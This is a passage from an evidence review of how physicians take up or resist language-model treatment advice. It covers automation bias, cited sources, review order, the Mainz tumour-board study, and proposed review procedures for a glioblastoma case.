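*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that tested whether a warning helps. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating supplied by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher,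 although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

That is a worthwhile gain from a small addition, and it fits the stromal tumour results, which suggested that a second model could provide a useful warning. But the researchers had planted the errors in the advice. Errors that a model makes by itself may be harder for other models to spot, because those models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text. If the second model approved wrong advice, the doctor would have one more reason to accept it.

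### A prediction against a trial in myeloma

Cancer doctors also follow a computer's prediction when it conflicts with stronger evidence. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, asked 32 physicians to choose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of a patient with newly diagnosed myeloma. The physicians first saw the results of a randomised trial, which favoured red every time. They then saw a machine-learning model's predictions of that patient's survival and side effects, and chose again. Finally, they learned how researchers had trained and tested the model. Both the trial and the model were simulated, and the model was not a language model.

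When the prediction agreed with the trial and the patient resembled those in it, all 32 chose red. When the model predicted no survival benefit from red, 21 of the 32 (66%) switched to blue. When it also predicted worse side effects with red, 28 (88%) switched. They switched before they knew anything about the model's quality.

Those switches may not have been mistakes. The patient in both cases had high-risk genetic changes, and a good model might capture something about such patients that a trial's average result does not show. The simulation had no right answer, so it cannot show how often the physicians were misled.

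The results for another version of the patient are more worrying. He had kidney disease and was too unwell to have qualified for the trial, and the model had not been trained on anyone like him. Before learning about this gap in the training data, 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. Afterwards only 3 changed their choice again, although their confidence fell. One physician said in an interview that the warning seemed like "a disclaimer and not a big deal", because the model had performed well in testing. Another felt more confident because the developers had been honest about the gap.

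The warning had more effect in a similar case where the model also predicted worse side effects with blue, and 9 physicians changed their choice after reading it. So the physicians paid some attention to information about the model's quality, but many didn't understand it. In three of the cases, they read about an extra check that compared the model with the trial, and they adjusted their confidence based on its result, but 20 of the 32 could not then describe the check.

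Hussain and colleagues warn that their screen may have encouraged the switching. It labelled the trial's results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which makes the predictions sound more relevant. The physicians had to choose one of the two treatments and could not ask for more information. All were 40 or younger and 91% were still in training, so the results may not hold for the senior specialists who dominate a tumour board.

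### What 46 physicians did with CORA's answers

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of both rates in a dermatology paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook up to three times per question. A language model then picks an answer and lists the passages it used. In the main study that model was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

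Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians on their own were right in 521 of the 736 decisions (70.8%). After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 errors and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 608 correct (82.6%). Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

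The published counts also allow a breakdown by whether CORA was right.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate for good advice was 64.3% (110 of 171), and the resistance rate for bad advice was 64.6% (31 of 48). The physicians therefore rejected good advice about as often as they accepted bad advice, roughly one time in three.

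Physicians gave up 23 correct answers, 17 of them after wrong advice from CORA. In the other six cases, CORA had given the same correct answer as the physician. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these cases, which may be slips.

The errors in the last row are the hardest for any reviewer to correct, because the reviewer must find a better answer than both their own and the model's. In 44 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, the physician had also been wrong, and none of those ended with the right answer. A weakness of the design is that every physician answered alone first and then with CORA, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the question again. But if rethinking alone corrected many errors, it should have corrected a few of these 44, though they were probably among the harder questions.

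The setting favoured CORA in other ways. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA rated the evidence it found as sufficient, which were fewer than half of the dermatology questions they had collected. The physicians picked from a short list of answers and had no patient to examine, whereas a tumour board has no such list and often has to notice that a test is missing before it can decide.

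### What a supporting citation changed

Chanda and colleagues then split both rates by whether the physician judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| Situation | With a supporting citation | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

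Good advice was more than twice as likely to persuade physicians when it came with a citation that seemed to support it. The effect was even larger for wrong advice, which led physicians to give up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with such a citation and 2 of 25 without one.

These rates come from only 48 decisions. One physician deciding differently would change the 34.8% rate by more than four percentage points. The confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% for the 34.8% rate and from 79% to 100% for the 92% rate. The intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

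The cause is also uncertain. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final choice, so those already persuaded may have rated the passages more generously. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, and these may both come with more convincing passages and change more physicians' minds. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly attach good, poor and irrelevant citations to the same answers, an experiment that Chanda and colleagues call for.

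On balance, the citations still helped in this study. When a citation seemed supportive, physicians gained 93 correct answers and lost 15, a net gain of 78. If they had been as sceptical of that advice as they were of advice without support, they would have gained about 41 and lost about 2, a net gain of about 39. Their trust was also partly justified. Among the 192 questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where at least two found a supporting passage and 65.8% of the rest.

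That balance depends on how often the system is right when it and the physician disagree. Among the cases with a supporting citation where only one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 and the physician in 23. At the rates in the table, the extra trust would do more harm than good if the physician's count reached about three quarters of CORA's.

A cited passage can be about the same subject as an answer without supporting it. For example, a model might cite a real guideline passage to support 15 sessions of radiotherapy for a 62-year-old man. A doctor who checks only the disease and the dose may not notice that the passage is meant for people aged 70 or over.

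Physicians in the CORA study had help that doctors usually lack, because the relevant sentences were highlighted and they had to rate each passage before deciding. They did not see which guideline or textbook a passage came from. In a hospital they would see the source, and the name of a respected guideline could make a misapplied passage more persuasive.

### Claim-by-claim checking and trust

Attaching citations to single claims instead of whole answers can make them easier to check. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this. A language model drafts an answer using retrieved guideline text. The system then splits the draft into "atomic" facts, each small enough to be true or false by itself, and compares each with passages from the guidelines. It can correct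 a claim that fails this check without rewriting the rest, and the reader sees the source beside each claim.

For the man with glioblastoma, the draft might be split into four claims: he should have radiotherapy, the dose is 60 gray in 30 sessions, he takes temozolomide daily during radiotherapy, and six cycles of temozolomide follow. If the model had written 75 mg per square metre for the later cycles, a check against the guideline, which gives 150 to 200 mg, could flag that claim. The doctor would have less to read than with a list of sources at the end of the page.

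The method is worse at catching omissions, because there is no claim to check when the draft leaves out a treatment. Like other checks against the literature, it cannot catch a misread patient record.

In May 2026 Adams, Marx and colleagues, including several developers of claim-by-claim checking, reported a randomised trial of its effect on trust in AI treatment recommendations. The 356 clinicians gave 21 ratings each, 7,476 in total. The share of clinicians expressing trust was 26.9% at baseline and 66.5% with claim-by-claim checking. The standardised difference (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the ratings) was 0.94, which researchers usually call large. More traditional ways of explaining the advice produced differences of 0.25 to 0.50.

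This is a large effect, and the trial was almost eight times the size of the CORA study and in a setting closer to cancer treatment. However, the outcome was clinicians' trust, not the quality of their decisions. The abstract doesn't report how many recommendations were wrong or give trust separately for right and wrong ones, so the result does not establish that clinicians became better at telling them apart.

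The overall trust rate of 66.5% could result from very different behaviour. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations were wrong. Clinicians would trust about 66.5% overall if they trusted 74% of the right recommendations and none of the wrong ones, or 63% of the right ones and all of the wrong ones. The method would be a success in the first case but a hazard in the second. If all the recommendations were right, more trust was a gain in this trial, but the trial would not have tested what happens when one is wrong.

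Two studies cited by Chanda and colleagues give reason to ask for the breakdown. In one, citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when researchers had picked the citations at random. In the other, heat maps on medical images made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. Claim-by-claim checking may well do better, since it is meant to remove false claims before anyone reads them. But that benefit would come from better advice, and doctors could still be poor at noticing the errors that remain.

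*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) reports a smaller trial in which 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot on ten urological cancer cases. UroBot shows its guideline sources within the text. It scored 73% for correct recommendations, against 50% for ChatGPT, and 84% for sources that the urologists could verify, against 35%. The urologists also trusted UroBot more, as one would hope given its better scores, but the abstract does not report whether its sources also made them more willing to accept its wrong recommendations.

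### When the model does better alone

The main concern so far has been that doctors fail to overrule bad advice. Some of the best-known trials suggest that they also overrule good advice.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why physicians using GPT-4 scored so much lower than GPT-4 alone. They may have prompted it badly, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

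In later trials, physicians did better with a model than without one, but not clearly better than the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2025 trial on decisions about patient care in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but did not outperform GPT-4 alone. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians made better diagnoses with a model than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it first or second. Again, the combination was not clearly better than the model alone. In August 2026, the trade magazine Medical Economics cited a review of 52 clinical studies with a similar result. It partly attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is reportedly strongest among highly trained experts.

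The same pattern appears in the CORA study. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 608. They corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors but replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers with wrong ones. If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right in 36 more decisions.

This is a serious argument against assuming that review always makes advice safer, but it gives every error equal weight. Three of GPT-5-Thinking's 100 lung cancer answers received very low grades, although its average grade was high. A reviewer who stopped answers like those but caught no other errors could be worth having, even if they also made some unnecessary changes. The trials also gave the model an advantage it would not have on a ward, because someone had already written down the relevant facts. A doctor can phone the pathologist or see that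 the patient is much frailer than the summary suggests.

Physicians are willing to change their minds after seeing a model's advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. Before seeing GPT-4's advice, only 12% chose the right answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department with a full dose of aspirin. After they saw the advice, the average score across four questions rose from 47% to 65% for physicians whose video showed a white man, and from 63% to 80% for those whose video showed a Black woman.

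But that gain depended on the version of ChatGPT. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, the same wrong answer that 62% of the physicians had chosen on their own. If those physicians had been as open to this advice, it would have confirmed their mistake.

Whether a doctor gains from a model therefore depends partly on which of them is better at the task. In Siena, GPT-4 agreed with the tumour board on whether to give radiotherapy in 76% of cases, and the specialist agreed with the board in 90%. GPT-4 and the specialist disagreed in about 21% of cases. Because the answer was yes or no, exactly one of them matched the board each time they disagreed. Per 100 patients, GPT-4 alone matched the board in 3 or 4 cases, and the specialist alone did in 17 or 18. A specialist who took GPT-4's advice at the rates seen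 in the CORA study would gain about two matching decisions per 100 patients and lose about six, so her agreement with the board would fall from 90% to about 86%.

This is only an illustration, because physicians answering dermatology questions may behave differently from a radiation oncologist, who might also resist the model's advice more firmly if she knew it performed worse than she did. If the model matched the board as often as she did, the same rates would give her a small gain. Many current models are probably closer to that than GPT-4 was, but nobody has repeated the Siena study to find out.

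The kind of task also matters. In a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women that Sánchez reviews, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. He suggests that a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, doctors should find some errors in adjuvant advice much more easily than others. A doctor can look up a temozolomide dose in a minute, but to check advice to observe a grade 2 meningioma after complete removal, she has to work through the case herself because there is no specific guideline recommendation to compare it with.

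Her ability to do that may decline over time. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI support, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real and extends to treatment decisions, a doctor who has relied on a model for a year may less often have a correct answer of her own to defend.

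## How should physician review be arranged around a tumour board?

A hospital could ask one doctor to check every claim the model writes, but few could spare the time. An oncologist who did this for Almeida and colleagues took about 95 minutes per patient. At that rate, checking 20 patients before a board meeting would take 31 hours and 40 minutes. Even at 45 minutes per patient, the time for the quickest case, it would take 15 hours. Almeida and colleagues suspect that doctors facing this much work might prefer to look up the answer themselves in sources they trust.

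Boards have only a few minutes per patient, and Dhiman and colleagues cite evidence that the quality of information falls and members contribute less as a long meeting goes on. Any workable arrangement therefore has to focus the doctors' attention on a small part of the model's output.

### Who should form a view first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 paper by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, provides the best evidence on whether doctors should read a model's advice before or after forming their own view. Seventy American doctors, 39 of them still in training, each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Twenty-seven read the model's analysis before writing their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the model and could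 revise their answers.

| | Model first | Model second |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 10 min 31 s | 11 min 28 s |
| Model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Model's list included all the doctor's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The last two rows come from a sample of 29 cases per group.

The 43 doctors averaged 75% before they consulted the model, so both orders seem to have helped. A second look at the case may explain some of the second group's gain, though. The three-point gap between the orders could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

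That favours letting the model go first, but it may not carry over to a tumour board. GPT-4 alone averaged 87% on these cases, compared with 75% for the doctors, so relying on it more would tend to raise their scores. Among the 43 doctors, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the model's analysis and fell in 12. In Siena, the specialist outperformed GPT-4, so relying on it would have led her to replace some correct decisions with wrong ones. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the model's answers, so they could not measure which order protects better against bad advice.

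The "model second" group did not get an independent second opinion either. GPT-4 was told to disregard the doctor's answers, yet its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in almost half the sampled cases. Lopez and colleagues found the same effect. The share of answers that contained at least three of an expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8% when the model was given those steps. In the trial's other group, the doctors had seen the model's answer. The trial therefore did not test the obvious alternative, in which the doctor and the model work from the same summary and neither is shown the other's answer until both have finished. This would take almost no extra effort, because the hospital can run the model beforehand and withhold its answer.

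The model can still be exposed to a doctor's view through the board's registration form, which often contains the referring doctor's comments and question, such as "radiotherapy alone?" Someone can delete these before running the model. If that is impractical, a partial remedy from Lopez and colleagues is to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in more than half the answers. Averaged across models, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%.

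A drawback of having physicians decide before they read the model's advice is that people are slow to give up a conclusion they have already reached. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made their own diagnosis and then read the advice corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. In the CORA study, the figure was 51%.

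### A real board that decided first

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* tested this order with a working board in Mainz, Germany. Before the meetings, the researchers gave the registration documents of 17 patients to Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20b, two open models small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The 8 to 12 specialists present did not know in advance which patients the models had assessed, and they saw the advice only after they had decided. The ethics committee required this, and allowed the board to change a decision only if a model's advice revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

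In one case, Gemma's output flagged an unexpected finding on a staging scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added an examination of it to its recommendation.

| | Gemma 3 12B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Same aim as the board (cure or palliation) | 16 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
| Board's first-line treatment, ranked first | 6 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
| Board's first-line treatment, at any rank | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
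| Members' ratings: could improve the decision | 28 of 93 | 19 of 83 |
| Members' ratings: potentially hazardous | 25 of 93 | 14 of 83 |

In all seven cases where gpt-oss-20b disagreed about the aim, it recommended more tests and no clear treatment. Five times it required a PET-CT scan first. Gemma gave clear recommendations more readily and made the one useful catch, but members marked its advice as potentially hazardous in more than a quarter of their ratings. Many of the factual errors concerned adjuvant treatment, which the models left out for patients with risk factors and recommended for patients without them. None of these errors changed a decision. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unknown whether the order was the reason.

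One improved decision in 17 is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 29%. If the models improved only one decision in 50, a study of this size would record at least one improvement 29% of the time. If they improved one in five, it would record one or none about 12% of the time. The study therefore cannot distinguish a barely useful tool from a very good one. Finding no harmful changes in 17 patients is also compatible with a true rate of harm of up to 20%. The researchers calculate that detecting an improvement would take about 240 patients, if the paired ratings differed in one direction for 13% of patients and in the other for 5%.

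The study shows that the arrangement fits into a real meeting. Preparation took around 15 minutes per patient, including the time to run both models, and discussing their advice took a few minutes more. The researchers concede that a board may be reluctant to reopen a decision it has just made.

### What should the doctor check?

The doctor reviews the summary first, because a misread pathology report undermines every later step. In Mainz a doctor already checks each registration for completeness before the meeting, and the researchers thought the models were most useful at this point, for finding gaps and inconsistencies. Gaps and inconsistencies that the model flags are also easy to verify. If it flags the IDH result as missing for the man with glioblastoma, his doctor can check the pathology report. A false alarm would take her a minute to rule out, whereas a false treatment recommendation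 might take an hour.

Models can also find gaps in a doctor's plan. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians planned care for 200 written scenarios. They followed the guidelines in 50.5% of scenarios when working alone and in 70.0% after reviewing a model's recommendations. Their initial plans fell short mostly because they left out tests, first-line treatments or safety checks. After the review, their plans moved up a grade in 51 scenarios and down in 6. They added an inappropriate test or treatment in 4.0% of scenarios and dropped a test the patient needed in 3.5%. Many of the gains came in hospital and specialist cases outside the physicians' own field. Specialists at a tumour board have fewer such gaps, so they should expect smaller gains.

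The form of an answer affects how fast anyone can check it. In Mainz, Gemma's answers had a median length of 256 words per patient despite a 100-word limit, while the board's own notes had a median of 20. For their breast cancer system, Dhiman and colleagues replaced free text with a fixed list of possible interventions, each of which the model had to mark "yes", "no" or "not enough information". They did this to make their evaluation less laborious, and did not time doctors using the list. The list would also make a reviewer's work easier, because each treatment and test has its own line and she doesn't have to remember which ones a free-text answer could have included.

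### Which patients need a full review?

If five of the 20 patients get the full 95-minute review and the other 15 get a ten-minute check of the main treatment, the total review time falls from almost 32 hours to about ten and a half. This is safe only if the five include most of the patients whose advice is wrong. If four of the 20 have wrong advice and the choice of five is no better than chance, on average only one of the four gets a full review.

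Complexity is an unreliable guide to which cases need full physician review. In the Siena study's subgroup analysis, 14 of the 22 disagreements with the reference standard were in cases the researchers had classed as simple. A rule that reserved full review for complex cases would have missed all 14. The systems in Almeida and colleagues' study did worst in stage III breast cancer, so complexity matters somewhat, but they scored almost as well in stage IV as in stage I.

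The model's own confidence is also a poor guide to which cases need a physician's review. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* tested a model that advised which drugs older patients could stop and let it pass uncertain cases to a human. Accuracy improved only marginally, because the model's stated confidence never fell below 54%, even when it was wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits in which models that read medical images averaged 82% to 97% confidence in their wrong answers.

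Letting a model abstain tends to replace unwarranted diagnoses with unwarranted abstentions. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test in psychiatry, most models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases that experts thought lacked sufficient information. Mistral 3.1 24B did so less often, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the cases that had enough information.

Hiding unreliable AI predictions can lead clinicians to leave out necessary treatment, even when the sorting is nearly perfect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI system (not a language model) predicted which of three causes each patient had. The researchers used the right answers to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct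 ones, which no hospital could do. In these cases, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions. Showing the message "the model defers to you" instead recovered part of the loss. But clinicians who saw that message left out necessary treatment more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

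Perhaps they took the message as a hint that there was nothing to treat, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. This is the wrong direction to err in glioblastoma, where undertreatment is more dangerous than overtreatment. A message that identifies the missing information, such as "IDH result missing, no advice given", might do less harm than one that only defers, but that needs testing.

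A board could also open the model's advice only for patients it finds difficult. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School to show AI advice only when the clinician is unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve performance on average. It worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Following this rule would save time, but the Mainz board might never have learned of the overlooked scan finding, since it had no reason to feel unsure.

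Disagreement between the doctors and a model that has not seen their view looks like a better trigger for closer review. Based on the counts from Chanda and colleagues, reviewing every disagreement between physicians and CORA would have covered between 30% and 36% of decisions, depending on how often the two shared the same wrong answer. It would have missed at most the 6% in which both were wrong, whereas the physicians alone were wrong in 29%. The review would still have had to reach the right answer to correct the errors it covered.

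Those were multiple-choice questions, and treatment plans can differ in many more ways. Gemma's first choice differed from the Mainz board's for 11 of 17 patients, so a trigger that fired on any difference would flag about two-thirds of patients and do little to sort them. The trigger would have to ignore differences in wording and detail and respond only to those that change the treatment.

### Can software label the advice that needs review?

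A hospital could also have a second system audit each recommendation. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenMTB-Audit* on 500 invented lung cancer patients, each with a proposed drug. The auditor had to choose one of four labels. "Supported" means the drug suits the tumour and the patient. "Partially supported" means it suits the tumour, but an oncologist should check something about the patient, such as poor performance status or extensive earlier treatment. "Unsupported" means it does not suit the tumour, and "insufficient information" means a critical fact is missing.

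They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each with four kinds of instruction, and also wrote a program that applies fixed rules without a language model. The table shows the share of cases labelled correctly by the program and by GPT-4o with a checklist, the most accurate of the eight language model set-ups.

| Correct label | Cases | GPT-4o with checklist | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 200 | 75% | 84% |
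| Partially supported | 60 | 0% | 93% |
| Unsupported | 180 | 98% | 100% |
| Insufficient information | 60 | 58% | 87% |

GPT-4o with the checklist flagged a quarter of the sound recommendations, and the program flagged 16%. For a board with 20 sound recommendations, that is five false alarms with GPT-4o and about three with the program. At 95 minutes each, the false alarms would take roughly eight hours with GPT-4o and five with the program.

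The second row is the most troubling, because "right drug, but check the patient" is the message a reviewing doctor most needs. All eight set-ups had the definition of the label in their instructions, yet they mislabelled between 83.3% and 100% of these cases. Ashrafi and colleagues call this "over-refusal", a confusing name because they include cases that the model approved without any warning as well as cases that it rejected. They write that GPT-4o with the checklist approved 31 of the 60 and rejected 29, but they also report that 97% of its "supported" labels were correct. These figures are inconsistent, because even if it had labelled all 200 sound recommendations correctly, 31 wrong approvals would bring that percentage down to 87% at most. The split between approvals and rejections matters to a hospital because a wrong rejection wastes time, while a wrong approval can hurt the patient.

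The rule-based program had an advantage because its rules and the test cases drew on the same store of evidence. When Ashrafi and colleagues removed five of the tumour types from that store, it labelled only 47.9% of the affected cases correctly, mostly because it now reported insufficient information, which is at least a safe way to fail. The language models were 2024 versions of the GPT-4o family, and current ones may well use the middle label better. The test also concerned targeted drugs chosen by mutation, so it provides little evidence on whether a man with glioblastoma should have 15 or 30 sessions of radiotherapy.

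### Who reviews, and what do they write down?

Ashrafi and colleagues also asked two oncologists to label 50 of the cases. One agreed with the intended label every time and the other in 34 cases. The second oncologist recognised 19 of the 20 unsupported drugs but only 1 of the 10 cases labelled as lacking information, because this oncologist was often willing to decide on the molecular evidence available. A single reviewer may therefore be enough to stop a plainly wrong drug. Good oncologists differ on whether a record is complete enough to decide, so that question is better settled by the board.

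A board also allows each specialist to check the part of the advice they know best. One of the models in Mainz mistook a sampling procedure for an operation that had left tumour behind, which a surgeon would notice at once and a medical oncologist might not. For the man with glioblastoma, the pathologist should confirm the IDH and MGMT results, the radiologist the residual tumour, and the radiation oncologist the dose. No trial has compared this division of labour with a single reviewer. The evidence on experience is at least a reason not to leave the whole task to the most junior doctor, who may be the one with time for it.

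A 20-word board note is too short to explain why the board accepted or refused a model's advice. The hospital should keep the summary given to the model, the model's name and version, its full answer, the board's decisions before and after seeing that answer, and a sentence of reasons. It may not be able to recreate the answer later, because Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave different doctors different recommendations for the same case. The hospital can use the two recorded decisions to calculate its own adoption and resistance rates and audit for bias. Dhiman and colleagues suggest automatic transcripts of the discussion as an aid to audit. These would save typing, but transcription software can confuse similar medical terms, so someone would have to check the sentences that bear on the decision.

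Writing a reason takes perhaps a minute per patient, but physicians may soon start writing "clinical judgement" every time. None of these studies tested whether requiring a reason improves the decision. The record may also have legal uses, but its main purpose is to let the hospital check whether the review works.

### One procedure for the man with glioblastoma

These pieces can be combined into a procedure that a board could run with its present staff.

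| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the input | A doctor compares the summary with the pathology report, operation note and latest scan, and updates the Karnofsky score | Doctors in Mainz already check registrations; effect on model errors untested |
| 2. Find gaps | The model lists missing or conflicting facts, and the doctor resolves them before the meeting | Suggested by experience in Mainz; not measured |
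| 3. Seal the advice | The model fills in a fixed form from the corrected summary, which contains no proposed plan; the coordinator holds the form back | Tests in diagnosis show that a stated plan sways models; the form itself is untested with reviewers |
| 4. Decide | The board discusses the patient and agrees on a plan | Feasible in 17 patients; not compared with other orders |
| 5. Compare | The coordinator reads out only the differences that would change treatment | Inference |
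| 6. Resolve | The relevant specialist checks each difference against the original record and the full guideline passage; the board amends its plan only if it overlooked or misjudged something | The rule for amendments comes from Mainz; the rest is inference |
| 7. Record | The coordinator notes what the board accepted or refused, and why | Inference |

Suppose the summary omits the IDH result. The model reports this at the second step, and the man's doctor finds in the pathology report that there is no mutation. At the meeting, the board recommends 60 gray in 30 sessions with temozolomide. The coordinator then opens the form, which also lists temozolomide but gives 15 sessions. The radiation oncologist reads the passage supporting that line and sees that it applies to patients aged 70 or over. The board keeps its plan, and the coordinator writes, "15 sessions refused. Schedule is for older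 patients; he is 62, Karnofsky 90."

The form might also recommend the electric-field device when the board had not. Neither choice is a mistake, so the useful response is to raise the option with the patient. But if the model had flagged residual tumour on the scan after surgery when the summary recorded "complete removal", the board would have overlooked a fact and should reconsider.

At 15 minutes of preparation per patient, as in Mainz, a list of 20 patients would take five hours, though doctors already spend some of that time checking registrations. If comparing the model's recommendation with the board's takes three minutes per patient, the meeting would be an hour longer. Most of the time saved, compared with 32 hours, comes from not reading the model's reasons and citations when the two recommendations match. Some of those reasons will be false, but this is tolerable because the board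 has already reached its plan for its own reasons.

The procedure is weakest when the board and the model rely on the same mistake. If the summary wrongly reports an IDH mutation and the first step does not catch it, both will plan for an astrocytoma, and comparing their plans will not reveal the error. The pathologist, who has the slides, is then the last safeguard.

In a hospital without a board, the treating doctor would write down her own plan before opening the form, and send any difference between the two that affects treatment to a specialist elsewhere. If she rarely treats brain tumours, the model may well be more accurate than she is, as GPT-4 was in the order trial. She would then lose more than a specialist board would by sticking to her first answer.

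### What registered trials could add

Sun Yat-Sen Memorial Hospital in Guangzhou is running a randomised trial that comes close to this use. According to FindATrial's *AI language tools to help tumor care teams write MDT reports*, 40 junior doctors write board reports on 20 patients across five types of cancer, with or without a language model. The main outcomes are the reports' accuracy and the time they take. Tundra Space's *Evaluating Large Language Models as Decision Support Agents in Pan-Cancer Tumor Boards* adds that three experts score the reports and that the trial should finish on 31 December 2026. The trial could show whether a model helps inexperienced doctors prepare a case. The registry entries do not mention planted errors or a count of the wrong suggestions that doctors accept, so a better average could again hide reports that the model made worse.

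BEACON, a study led by the Paris public hospitals, will test tumour boards as a reference standard for models. According to TrialX's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, two independent boards for each of five cancer groups will assess the same invented patients as the models, 100 patients in all. (TrialX lists five models, but Tundra Space's account, under the same title, lists six.) Before collecting data, the researchers fixed a table of acceptable options under European and American guidelines, which they will use to judge both boards and models. They will also count recommendations that could cause serious harm, including the boards' own, which the lung cancer study in Split did not do. BEACON should show how often two competent boards disagree, which will help in interpreting disagreement between a board and a model. But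 it leaves out brain tumours and incomplete records, and no doctor in the study will review a model's advice.

A third study, listed by Veeva as *Evaluation of decision compatibility between a multidisciplinary cancer board and ChatGPT 4o*, will compare the board's decisions with the model's for 100 patients. It will provide another agreement rate, but the model is already out of date.

*How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* recommends starting with silent studies, in which the model runs on real patients and nobody acts on its answers. A hospital could do this with the sealed forms from the third step and learn how often its own model errs before any doctor sees the advice. To find out whether patients are safer when doctors see the advice first or decide first, researchers have to observe how doctors respond to wrong advice. Suppose doctors reach the right plan in 65% of such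 cases when they see the advice first and in 80% when they decide first. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 140 cases with wrong advice in each group. If the model is wrong for one patient in ten, each group needs about 1,400 patients. If researchers instead use prepared cases and plant an error in half of them, each group needs 28 doctors reviewing ten cases each, or somewhat more because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

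## Who is responsible, and what do regulators and professional bodies require?

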